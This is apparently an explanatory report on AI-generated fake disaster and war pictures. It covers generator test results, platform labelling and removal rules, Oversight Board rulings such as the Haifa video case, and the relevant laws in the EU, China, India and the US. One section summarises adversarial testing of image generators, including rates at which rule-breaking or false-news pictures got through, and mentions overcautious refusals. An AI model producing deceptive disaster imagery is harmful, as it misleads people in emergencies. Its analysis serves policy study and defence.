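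When the same company supplies both the map and the fake, people probably trust the fake more and the map less. Brady Africk, who analyses satellite images at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, told AFP that convincing fakes erode trust in satellite imagery and make researchers' jobs harder. Nobody has tested whether viewers believe a fake more readily when it comes from Google Earth, and there was little chance to because the tool lasted only one day. Even without a test, the company could easily have foreseen that a reference work is a bad place for invented pictures.

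GeoConfirmed went too far in suggesting that disinformation was perhaps the tool's only practical use. Tewkesbury's planners could have used it to show residents what a one-metre flood would look like from above. But they didn't need realistic water for that, and flat blue shading over the true satellite view would have shown the same depth with much less risk.

### How often do generators make false news pictures?

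The clearest published rate is still from NewsGuard's 2025 test, in which Nano Banana Pro produced a picture for all 30 false claims. The sample is small but enough to rule out frequent refusals of claims like these, since a generator that refused one in ten would produce all 30 pictures only about 4% of the time. The rate for disasters could differ.

AFP's tests of Google Earth in July 2026 involved disasters and attacks. AFP lists seven false scenes that the tool produced but not how many it requested, so the tests show that the tool would make such pictures, but not how often.

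OpenAI's figures look far better. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it wrote to make the system break its rules. With the main model, 77.0% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, 21.9% to a blocked one and 1.09% to a picture that broke the rules and would have reached the user. That last rate was 0.35% for political prompts and 0.64% for violent ones. The previous version's overall rate was 1.64%, but the difference could be due to chance.

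NewsGuard counted pictures that illustrated a false claim, while OpenAI counted pictures that violated its policies, so comparing NewsGuard's 100% with OpenAI's 1.09% doesn't show that OpenAI is a hundred times safer. OpenAI's categories include sex, hate, gore, extremism and self-harm, but none for invented disasters or false news. The closest is a miscellaneous group that includes fabricated depictions of real people, where 1.64% got through.

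A realistic picture of brown water on Church Street contains nothing such a test would obviously catch. If someone asked for bodies floating past the shops and got an empty flooded street instead, OpenAI's method would presumably count that as a success. But the empty street might well be the more effective fake, because people would share it more freely.

The companies' generators do produce some false news pictures. Fact-checkers found OpenAI's watermark in the Nepal and Gaza fakes, and Google's in the fake of Ostrovsky. These cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar requests the companies refused.

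OpenAI has published one violation rate from ordinary use, which dates from May 2022. The company reported that it had identified 0.05% of more than three million DALL·E 2 images as possible violations and confirmed about 30% of those, or roughly 450 images, according to The Decoder. The early users were invited testers, who had more reason than the general public to follow the rules, and the figure includes only violations that OpenAI noticed.

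A useful audit would give several generators the same requests within hours of a real disaster. Some would ask for pictures of a named street that look like phone photos, and others for harmless things such as a flood map or a cartoon. Researchers could then report how many false pictures each generator made and how many reasonable requests it refused. Without the second number, a company could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and DALL·E 2's trouble with the tug-of-war shows that too much caution is a real problem.

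### Models that anyone can download

Enforcing all of these rules depends on people using the generator through the company's own service. When someone runs Alibaba's Qwen-Image on a gaming PC, the company sees neither the prompt nor the picture, so it would struggle to detect a violation.

Open-weight models also can't be recalled. Google removed a button from Google Earth in a day, but if a new open-weight model turned out to be unusually good at fake satellite images, its maker could delete only the official download, not the copies already on other people's machines. The maker also couldn't temporarily filter the name of a city hit by an earthquake, as a closed service could. Provenance signals are optional too, because whoever runs the model decides whether to mark its output.

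Keeping a model closed seems to limit some kinds of abuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers, removed explicit pictures from the training data, filtered prompts and results, and suspended suspicious accounts. Some sexual images still got through, but the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 to make intimate fakes of particular people on a large scale.

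That success may not carry over to news pictures. A filter can recognise a naked body in a picture, and a company can leave such pictures out of its training data. A fake news picture of a flood looks exactly like a legitimate illustration of one, so a filter has much less to distinguish them by. Leaving floods out of the training data would also deprive planners, film-makers and children's authors of pictures they have good reason to make.

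Restrictions on closed generators probably prevent some hoaxes, although some people consider them pointless because a determined hoaxer can download a model instead. A state propaganda agency has the staff and hardware to do that. But someone who sees a river rising, wants attention and has only a phone will probably use whatever generator is already on it. If the generator refuses, some of these people will give up or post an old photograph, which is usually easier to expose than a generated image.

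No one knows how many hoaxers would give up. Free models also limit how strict the makers of closed models can be without losing customers. A company that refuses every picture of a flood will lose a town council that wants one, because the council can make the same picture with Qwen-Image for the price of the electricity.

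## What do social media platforms require?

Platforms such as Facebook can judge a picture of a flooded Church Street by its caption, which the generator did not have. They can also check who is posting it and whether other users have complained.

No platform has enough staff to review every post, so most of the rules rely on users to disclose that they used AI. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all generally allow realistic synthetic pictures. They differ in how they respond when someone doesn't disclose one, and in whether a synthetic picture of a disaster can stay up if it is disclosed.

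### Meta's test of harm and its labels

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under its *Misinformation* policy, it removes a false claim about a disaster only if expert partners, such as local human rights groups, have found the claim likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm. A fake video of an official cancelling a tsunami warning could meet that test, but the pictures of Walt Disney World under water probably would not.

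In public health emergencies, the harm can include catching or spreading a disease, and health authorities judge the claim. A synthetic video telling mourners in Ituri that they can safely wash the dead would be a strong candidate for removal. A generated picture of an Ebola ward with one visitor in ordinary clothes would be a weak candidate, although people who doubt the disease is real could readily cite it as evidence.

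Meta says it does not ban all misinformation because "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". This is a fair point about emergencies, since a post saying Church Street is flooded could be false at nine o'clock and true at ten.

Meta labels some of the fakes that it leaves up. The fullest public account of its labels comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts. The Board's rulings on particular posts bind Meta, but its recommendations don't. According to the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, Meta had three labels for manipulated media when the Board examined them. Meta applied one of them, "AI Info," automatically to still images whose files contained a generator's metadata, but to video and audio only if the poster disclosed that they had used AI.

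The other two labels are "High Risk", for altered media that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter, and "High Risk AI", for such media that also shows reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply these, after a post has been escalated to them. None of the three labels automatically reduced a post's reach, though people who tried to reshare a labelled post might see a pop-up first.

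Outside the US, independent fact-checkers can rate a post false, and Meta may then show it to fewer people. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end this programme in the US and move to Community Notes, which users write. A post showing a fake flood in San Francisco can therefore get a note on Facebook, but American fact-checkers can't trigger a reduction in its reach the way fact-checkers in the Philippines could.

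### Facebook's limits on reach

Meta told the Oversight Board that it penalised people for not disclosing AI only after repeated failures, and only once a case had reached its staff. On 2 December 2026 it extended the penalties to single posts. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook now stops recommending realistic AI content if it detects the AI and the poster has not disclosed it. Facebook tells the poster that it has limited the post's reach, and the poster can add the label or ask for a review. It restricts the whole profile or page of anyone who repeatedly fails to disclose. Instagram made the same change.

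The rule also requires labels on photorealistic images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). A Meta help page from before the change required a label on a realistic AI video of people walking around a market, but not on any still image. Someone who posted the image of the Pentagon explosion or the girl with the puppy would not have had to label it. InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) reports that the ordinary label now reads "AI content" and that Meta admits its detection makes mistakes and misses some content.

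The penalty applies to recommendations, so a page's own followers can presumably still see an undisclosed fake. Disclosure makes the post eligible for recommendation again. Someone who posts an invented flood as "Church Street right now" and ticks the AI box has complied with the labelling rule, even though the caption is false. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts that Meta will enforce even this much, given how much synthetic content is already on its platforms.

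### YouTube, TikTok and X

Since March 2024, YouTube has required uploaders to disclose when a realistic video makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a scene that never happened. A video of the Tewkesbury flood made to look like phone footage needs a label, but a cartoon of it doesn't. The label usually appears in the video's description, but YouTube puts a more prominent one on the player for subjects such as news and health. In May 2026 it announced automatic labelling, which makes it less dependent on uploaders being honest.

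A disclosure rule does little to help a victim's family. YouTube left up the videos mocking Renée Good that Mantzarlis reported, which is roughly what one would expect from a rule that targets deception rather than mockery.

TikTok has the strictest rule of the four on disasters. It requires labels on realistic AI content and bans AI content that misleadingly depicts a crisis event, such as a war or a natural disaster, even when it is labelled. Moderators have to decide what is misleading, and a reconstruction with an honest caption might be allowed. During Hurricane Melissa, TikTok removed some fakes and only labelled others.

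Under its most specific rule, in force since March 2026, X suspends creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they used AI. An older rule, from when the company was called Twitter, lets it label or remove deceptively altered media that is likely to cause serious harm.

| Platform | Trigger | Label | Removal | Reach | Payment |
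|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Realistic AI images, video or audio | "AI content", or a High Risk label after staff review | Likely contribution to imminent physical harm | No recommendations for undisclosed AI that Meta detects | Flagged misinformation may lose earnings |
| YouTube | Realistic altered or invented scenes | Uploader's disclosure or automatic label | Misleading manipulation with a serious risk of grave harm | Disclosure alone does not limit it | Repeated non-disclosure can cost a creator their place in the payment programme |
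| TikTok | Realistic AI content, with a stricter rule for crises | Required | Misleading AI depictions of crisis events, even with a label | Unverified claims about emergencies can lose recommendations | None from a removed video |
| X | Undisclosed AI video of armed conflict | Disclosure by the person posting | Only under the older rule on harmful deception | No limit in the March rule | 90-day suspension from revenue sharing |

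### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a 23-second AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, smoke and rubble, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). The text across it read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down", and white birds in the video flew unnaturally. The page presented itself as a news source, but the person posting was in the Philippines. Missiles were falling on Haifa, a city in northern Israel, at around that time.

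The Oversight Board found that six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. Software that looks for misinformation queued it for outside fact-checkers that same day, but they never reached it. This was not unusual, because Meta flags more posts than they can check. The news agency AFP identified a very similar video from TikTok as false and AI-generated. But Meta applies a fact-checker's rating only to identical and nearly identical copies, and the added text may have made this video count as different.

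The post got more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated, but the user who appealed to the Board may not have realised this. They complained that Meta was allowing "terrorism acts" on its platform.

All of this happened while Meta's emergency measures were in force. Under its Crisis Policy Protocol, Meta assigns more resources and adjusts its response when there is a risk of imminent harm. It had applied the protocol to Israel since October 2023 and to Iran from the start of the war. It had also declared the war a "Trending Event", which is supposed to help fact-checkers find viral false claims. Neither step changed the automated systems or the thresholds that determined which posts a person would see. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran.

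The Board took up the case in November 2025, and Meta defended leaving the post up without a label. Meta said that no expert partner had warned it about the video, and that too much time had passed for a label to matter by the time its policy team looked at the post. The second reason is weak because Meta was responsible for the delay. The Board had also found several other versions on Meta's platforms weeks after the original, all unlabelled.

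The Board then asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one for artificially boosting engagement, and one because its owner also owned a disabled account. This removed the page and the video. It was the most effective action in the case, and it did not depend on whether the video was true. Meta could have taken it in June if anyone had looked at the page.

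### Why the Board wanted a label

In its ruling of 10 March 2026, the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the video did not have to come down. The video exaggerated the damage and probably distressed people who believed it, but the Board thought it unlikely to provoke violence by Israeli civilians or influence the government's response to Iran.

This reasoning is mostly about violence, though Meta's test also covers physical harm. Someone in Haifa might have driven towards the supposed destruction to look for a relative while missiles were still landing, but there is no evidence that anyone did. The same reasoning could miss the main danger of a fake earthquake or tsunami, which is that people go to the wrong place.

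The Board faulted Meta for relying on the absence of a warning from its partners instead of making its own assessment. At the time, many of those partners were telling the Board that Meta had become less responsive to them.

The Board thought the video needed a High Risk AI label because the page posed as a news outlet and presented the video as live footage of a war in which civilians' lives were at risk. The Board tests restrictions on speech against international human rights law, which requires a clear rule, a legitimate aim such as protecting people's safety, and the least intrusive measure that would work. In the Haifa ruling, it repeated a principle from an earlier case about an altered video of President Biden, that the risk of deceiving viewers does not by itself justify limits on what people may post. Removal would have gone too far because there was no imminent harm to prevent.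 Viewers would have known from a label what they were watching, and the post could have stayed up.

Some members thought a label was not enough. They wanted Meta to demote such posts or stop recommending them during a war, because deception can leave people without the reliable information they need to hold governments to account, even if it causes no immediate physical harm.

The Oversight Board had reached a similar result earlier in *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*. It let Meta leave up a manipulated video posted during a political crisis in the Philippines, but found that the video should have had the High Risk label. It also asked Meta to explain its labels to the public. In March 2026 the Board noted that its decisions were still the only detailed public description of the labels.

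### Meta's response

Meta replied to the Board's seven recommendations on 8 May. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, goes through the response as one of the Board's co-chairs, so this is the account of a disappointed party:

- Meta declined to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.
- It said it already had ways to act on dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for partners.
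- It said it had partly implemented three recommendations, on better detection, on showing users Content Credentials, and on adding provenance information and watermarks to the output of its own AI tools.
- It was still assessing whether it could apply High Risk labels much more often, and whether to publish its penalties for people who don't disclose AI.

On the second point, Meta cited "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", which its staff and outside experts prepare before critical events. This could work for hurricanes, since there are days of warning and the same lies tend to return. It is much less useful for earthquakes. Mansour objects more generally that the method can't keep up with crises Meta hasn't predicted.

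The undecided question about High Risk labels matters most for breaking news, since the Haifa video went without one only because there was no one to apply it. Mansour says Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations in full or in part since 2021, although a few have been under assessment for more than two years. WITNESS, the human rights video network, wrote after the ruling that the same failures were continuing in the 2026 conflict.

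### The September 2026 rulings

On 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes of women in British public life. It called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for the rapid rise of AI-generated content (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

One AI video falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland making inflammatory remarks about refugees. She reported it herself, and again no human reviewed it. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a majority found that Meta had to remove the video because it was hate speech against refugees. Otherwise, the majority would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred a milder label. Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels.

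The other video altered a news interview with a young Muslim woman who campaigned for better health education in order to mock her. She appeared to announce a new official health post and give dietary advice while eating junk food. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company had left the video up because of how it interpreted its harassment policy. The policy protects private adults from "unwanted manipulated imagery", but Meta read this as not covering fabricated actions. Meta promised to comply with the Board's decision within seven days.

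That reading would leave many victims of disasters and attacks unprotected. The fake picture of Arsen Ostrovsky having blood applied to his face was harmful because it fabricated his actions. The Board overturned Meta's decision, which gives someone in his position a better argument, but one ruling about a campaigner does not change the policy.

Neither September case involved a disaster, but both show that a platform can have reasons besides falsity to remove a fake. The rulings came with nine recommendations. In the councillor's case, the Board asked Meta to use High Risk labels in more situations, do more to slow the spread of deceptive AI content, increase penalties for accounts that keep sharing it and publish more data on labels. The Board also wants Meta to prioritise AI content that users report, according to *Oversight Board Says Meta's Rules For AI Deepfakes* (Bell, 2026). That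 would have helped with the Haifa video, which users reported nine times but no reviewer examined. The December limits on reach go some way towards slowing the spread, though the rulings may not have prompted them.

### Payment for views

Mansour names two purposes behind fake war footage: psychological operations by the warring parties and income for individual creators. The Haifa page could have served the second, since it was eligible for Stars, a programme through which viewers send creators paid tips, until Meta removed the page. Its captions combined headlines about missiles, world leaders and wildfires with unrelated hashtags, which makes much more sense as a way to catch people searching for news than as propaganda. Whether the page earned anything from the video is not public.

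The Oversight Board notes that the BBC found just three fake videos from that war had more than 100 million views. Each attempt costs almost nothing with a generator, so a creator can post dozens of invented scenes and profit if one spreads. Profit also seems to have motivated the creators in Pakistan who posted invented Holocaust victims.

Meta bars content it has flagged as misinformation from earning money, and it restricts earnings from depictions of tragedy and conflict, including damage to property. A video of Haifa in ruins, posted on a page seeking Stars (paid tips from viewers), should have been checked under both rules. But enforcement depends on somebody noticing the video, and most views come in the first hours.

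X's rule targets creators' income, but it is narrow. It covers only video of armed conflict, which excludes the false San Francisco flood, though that was posted on X, and still images such as the fake satellite view of the American base in Bahrain. An account outside the revenue-sharing programme loses nothing under the rule, and such accounts include most ordinary users and any propagandist whose salary comes from a government. Creators who disclose their use of AI can still earn money from their videos.

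For creators in the programme, the deterrent depends on how often X catches them. Suppose X catches one undisclosed video in ten, and a creator earns about the same amount every day. The expected cost of posting a fake is then a tenth of 90 days' income, or nine days' income. A creator who thinks only about money would still post a fake that brings in two weeks' income over a weekend. To deter that creator, X would have to catch many more fakes or take back what the video earned.

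Even so, withholding payment is a good way to intervene. It leaves the post up, so it largely avoids the Board's objection to removal. There is no obvious reason to limit the rule to wars, since a fake flood can earn money as easily as a fake missile strike. Platforms could also hold back all earnings from posts about an ongoing disaster for a few days while someone checks the popular ones. Honest witnesses would still be paid, slightly late, but anyone caught posting a fake would earn nothing from it.

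### Label it or take it down?

In July 2024, Meta shortened its policy section on manipulated media and moved it from the list of content it removes to the list of content it labels, according to a Loyola University Chicago analysis that compared versions of the policy. The analysis criticizes labels for shifting responsibility onto users.

One good reason to prefer labels to removal is that moderators make mistakes. If Meta wrongly puts an AI label on a genuine video of a bombed street, people can still watch it and argue about it, but if Meta wrongly removes the video, the public may lose evidence of a crime. This risk is greatest in the first hours of an emergency, when moderators know least.

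Labels also suit synthetic images and videos of real events. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated, although the attack did happen. A rule that requires platforms to remove false claims might not apply to that post, since its claim was true, but an AI label would be accurate.

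Labels work only if platforms apply them, and the Haifa case gives little reason to think they do so reliably. The counts in Meta's *Labeling AI Content* cover only posts whose "AI info" label users saw or clicked on, so they don't measure what share of synthetic posts had no label. Labels also have to change what viewers believe, which experiments can test.

Meta's threshold for its stronger labels may be too high as well. Meta explains in *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) that it left a fake clip of Péter Magyar raging about automated phone calls unlabelled because the clip seemed to be a joke. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, replied that a label should apply whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. That standard is better for disasters, because an accurate label on a harmless picture has little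 downside and moderators in a hurry can't easily tell a "particularly high" risk from an ordinary one.

Neither approach does much for bereaved people. A labelled video of the drowned resident of Tewkesbury calling for help need not deceive anyone and puts no one in imminent danger, so her son has no grounds to have it removed under Meta's misinformation policy. He would have to rely on the harassment rules, which Meta has interpreted narrowly.

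While an emergency is still going on, the most practical way to handle false pictures of it is to stop recommending them, as some members of the Board wanted Meta to do. A platform could leave the "Church Street right now" post visible to the account's followers, but not recommend it to the rest of Tewkesbury until someone has checked it. If the flood is real, a genuine witness will have lost some reach for an hour or two. That matters because true warnings also need to travel fast, but platforms could shorten the delay by checking posts from the affected town first. Removal would still be right for a fake that sends people towards the water.

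## What does the law require?

Laws are harder to avoid than platform rules, but their requirements differ considerably. The EU mainly requires people to disclose that they used AI. China also requires disclosure, and it punishes false reports of emergencies. India puts most of the burden on platforms and generators. The US allows most false images unless someone uses them to raise a false alarm or defraud people.

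### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines deepfakes more broadly than everyday usage, where the word usually means a fake of a particular person. The Act's definition covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A realistic picture of a real street under water can therefore be a deepfake even if it shows no people, but a watercolour of the street is not one. A realistic picture of a flood in an invented street arguably falls outside the definition until someone adds a caption naming a real town.

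The duties are in Article 50, which Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* breaks down into four separate obligations. Two of them matter for pictures of disasters:

- Providers, the companies that build generators, must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made.
- Deployers, the people and organisations that use a generator, must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial, no later than when they first see it.

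An invisible watermark could help Google meet the marking duty, but it would not meet a newspaper's duty to tell its readers that an image was generated or manipulated with AI. The marking duty has an exception for standard editing, so a tool that only brightens a flood photograph need not mark it. Open-source systems get no general exemption from Article 50.

The largest gap is in the definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". A council or charity that publishes a realistic AI-generated flood picture has to disclose that it used AI, but a resident who makes one for the local Facebook group apparently does not. A page that earns money from views looks professional, though its owner might claim it is a hobby. Someone who reposts another person's picture has not used a generator, so on the Act's wording the duty seems to end with whoever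 made and first published it. This is a serious limitation, because clips like the San Francisco flood video reached new audiences through reposts.

Artists and satirists must still disclose a deepfake that is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits. The spoof pictures of Disney World would probably qualify for this lighter duty on Mouse Trap News, where everything is satire, but nothing about them was evidently satirical on a Facebook page that left out that context. The Act has no separate test of dignity, so a properly disclosed satire of a flood victim complies with Article 50 even if her family objects.

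The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since 2 August 2026. Providers of newer generators had to start marking output on the same day, while those whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both duties now apply in full. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, points out that people do not have to label pictures they generated and published before August.

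The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. A small newspaper would not be fined nearly that much for one picture, but the maximum is large enough to matter to a model maker.

Independent experts drew up a code of practice on marking and labelling that covers how to comply with Article 50, as Munch (2026) describes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day predicts in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance. A company that ignores the code still has to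 obey Article 50 and may have to do more to show that it complies.

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, but EU legislators did not add a similar ban for images of invented disasters. A charity that publishes a realistic image of a flood that never happened complies with Article 50 if it labels the image clearly. Each country's criminal law determines whether the charity has also raised a false alarm.

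### China's labels and the Chongqing bridge

China issued its first detailed rules on deepfakes in November 2022, and they required labels, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site. The current labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text on the picture. An implicit label is data in the file that identifies it as synthetic and names the service that made it.

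Platforms must check uploaded files for the implicit label. They must show viewers a notice if they find one, if the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, or if their own software detects signs that it is. Uploaders must declare AI content even if they are not professionals, so the measures cover the resident in the Facebook group, whom the EU's rules leave out. The measures also forbid maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels.

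Some creators think platforms now label too much. 购机甄选局's *AI生成内容免责牌失灵？* (2026), a self-published article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports complaints that a long human-written article can be labeled "generated by AI" at the top because of one decorative AI picture. If that is common, readers will learn to ignore the label, even when it appears on a fake image or video of a flood.

In April 2026, a ten-second AI-generated clip showed a fake collapse of an overpass in Chongqing's Nan'an district. Police detained the publisher even though the clip was accurately labeled as AI. 购机甄选局 reports that the publisher received six days of administrative detention, which Chinese police can impose without a trial.

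The police probably used Article 29 of China's law on public security penalties, which sets a detention of five to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours or falsely reporting a disaster. In minor cases the maximum is five days, or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140). The six-day detention would then mean that the police did not treat the case as minor, despite the label.

An honest label does not excuse a false emergency report. The publisher could argue that nobody who read the label was deceived, but the label told viewers only that no camera had recorded the scene. It did not tell them that the overpass was still standing, and a driver in Nan'an could have taken the clip for a reconstruction of a real accident that morning.

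Still, the principle is fair only if the publisher presented the clip as a report of a real emergency. If the same clip were captioned "What if this overpass fell?", it would be fiction, and detaining someone for it would be hard to defend.

### Who gets punished in China

On 24 November 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security publicised ten cases of AI-made rumours. One man's fake video showed a night market in Guangzhou under fast-flowing water almost as high as the power lines, though there had been no flood. Another video showed the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a tourist attraction, breaking as people fled. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) translates part of the bridge video's caption as "It's safer to stay at home."

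Police took "criminal compulsory measures" against both publishers, a term that covers arrest and bail but doesn't imply a conviction. According to the notice, which 华龙网's *公安部网安局公布2026年度使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例* (2026) reproduces, inventing a disaster or epidemic and spreading it online carries up to three years in prison if it seriously disrupts public order, and three to seven if the consequences are serious. A user who invented a norovirus outbreak in four provinces received only an administrative penalty, and the notice doesn't explain why that case was treated differently.

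The person who publishes the content is generally the one held liable. In Leshan, in Sichuan province, police penalised a woman for spreading a rumour after she posted her daughter's AI-generated video of a collapsing building, according to 红星新闻's *女子发布女儿用AI生成的“楼房垮塌”视频博流量* (2026). In Datong, an employee who invented a workshop explosion and a worker with burns over his entire face also received an administrative penalty, China Daily reports. During the floods of July 2026, the authorities detained 4 people and penalised 23 others over AI-made disaster content, according to the OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026). That entry, which is machine-written, also reports that the fakes disrupted emergency work in several provinces.

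None of these rules depends on the use of AI. On 17 July 2026, part of a mountain collapsed onto buildings in Pengshui, in Chongqing. 千龙网's *“公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频* (2026) includes a police notice about people punished for false claims about that disaster. One had posted a video of the rescue and called the event an earthquake. Another had said the landslide happened in a different part of Chongqing. Two more had repeated in writing, without checking, a claim that an exploding fireworks warehouse caused it.

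A law against false alarms can protect people from panic, but it also gives officials a way to silence early warnings, especially where courts seldom overrule the police. Someone who repeats a rumour in the first hour of a disaster may believe it, and may be right. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for "false comments" after he warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19.

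### India's 2026 rules

India amended its rules for internet companies in February 2026, effective 20 February. The rules now cover "synthetically generated information", which means realistic sound or pictures that people are likely to mistake for a real person or a real-world event. Like the EU's definition, this one includes events. Good-faith editing, such as adjusting colour or compressing a file, does not count.

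In India, services that let people create AI-generated content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent information about its origin. They must also take reasonable technical measures to stop users making certain unlawful content, including pictures that deceptively present a real-world event as having occurred. This second requirement goes further than EU law, which lets a generator produce an image of a fake flood as long as it marks the file. Labelling the prohibited content does not make it lawful in India, which is much the same conclusion the police in Chongqing reached.

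Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label any synthetic content they find. After a court or government order, a platform has three hours to remove unlawful content, down from 36. A platform that doesn't comply risks losing its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

A three-hour takedown deadline is sensible for a fake picture of a tsunami, but it leaves little time to check whether a street has really flooded. A platform that could lose its safe harbour will usually remove the picture before checking. The government ordering the removal may also be responsible for flood defences that have just failed, which would give it a reason to suppress genuine pictures.

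### Speech, alarms and fraud in the United States

An American law like China's would probably be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration such as the Medal of Honor. A majority of the justices refused to deny false statements First Amendment protection merely because they are false. Courts have applied similar reasoning to synthetic media. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

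Governments can still punish lies that cause particular kinds of harm. A federal hoax law makes it a crime to convey false information that people may reasonably believe about certain attacks, including bombings and terrorism. The Pentagon picture showed an event of this kind, though a prosecutor would have had to show intent. The law does not cover an invented flood. Some states' laws are broader. Texas makes it a crime to circulate a report of an emergency, knowing it is false, if the report would ordinarily bring out the emergency services.

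Fraud is easier to prosecute. In a 2003 case about telephone fundraisers for a veterans' charity, the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect people who deliberately mislead donors about where their money will go. Someone who uses AI-generated images of an orphan to collect donations online could face a wire fraud charge, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

Labelling is mostly a matter for the states. California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, requires makers of large generators to put a hidden disclosure in their output. The main federal law on synthetic pictures is the Take It Down Act, which the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing in May 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, real or fake, but doesn't cover other fakes, such as a picture of a clothed woman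 on the roof of a car.

### Who owns a dead person's face?

In the United States, defamation law does not protect the dead, and a person's right to privacy generally ends when they die. The right of publicity, which lets someone control the commercial use of their name and likeness, may survive. It lasts 70 years after death in California, 40 in New York and 100 in Indiana, while Wisconsin's statute protects only the living.

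These laws protect famous people better than ordinary victims of a tragedy. California's and New York's apply only if the person's likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because of the death. They mainly restrict advertising and merchandise, with broad exceptions for news, satire and art. Since 2025, California has also restricted digital replicas of dead people in films and recordings, with exceptions. These laws would do little to help a family upset by a free TikTok clip. The family would also find it difficult to sue over their distress. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected such a claim from a father after protesters picketed his son's military funeral with hateful messages, because they were speaking about public issues.

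Relatives have stronger rights in some other countries. The EU's data protection law does not cover the dead, but in Germany anyone who publishes a dead person's portrait within ten years of the death needs the consent of close relatives, with exceptions for matters such as contemporary history. Under that rule, Denise Fergus's protection would have expired 20 years before the TikTok clips of her son appeared. China's Civil Code lets a spouse, children or parents sue over misuse of a dead person's likeness and sets no fixed time limit. In India, however, the Delhi High Court refused in 2023 to stop a film about the late actor Sushant Singh Rajput, reasoning that his privacy and publicity rights had ended with his death and his father could not inherit them.

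### One flood picture under four laws

Suppose a river has flooded a real street. A resident generates a realistic picture of that street, adds an invented woman stranded on a car, and posts it without a label as "our street right now". Tewkesbury is under British law, so the table sets the example in a town under each of the four legal systems, with France representing the EU and Texas the US.

| Place | Person who posts | Maker of the generator | Platform |
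|---|---|---|---|
| France | No AI Act duty if acting privately, but possibly a crime if the picture could send rescuers out | Must mark the file | Must manage such risks if it is very large |
| China | Must declare the AI, and may be detained for exaggerating a disaster | Must add visible and hidden labels | Must look for labels and warn viewers |
| India | Possibly a crime if the false alarm leads to panic | Must label, and try to block deceptive scenes of events | Must ask about AI, label, and obey removal orders within three hours |
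| Texas | Possibly a crime if they know it would bring out the emergency services | At most, a hidden disclosure under California's law | Usually immune |

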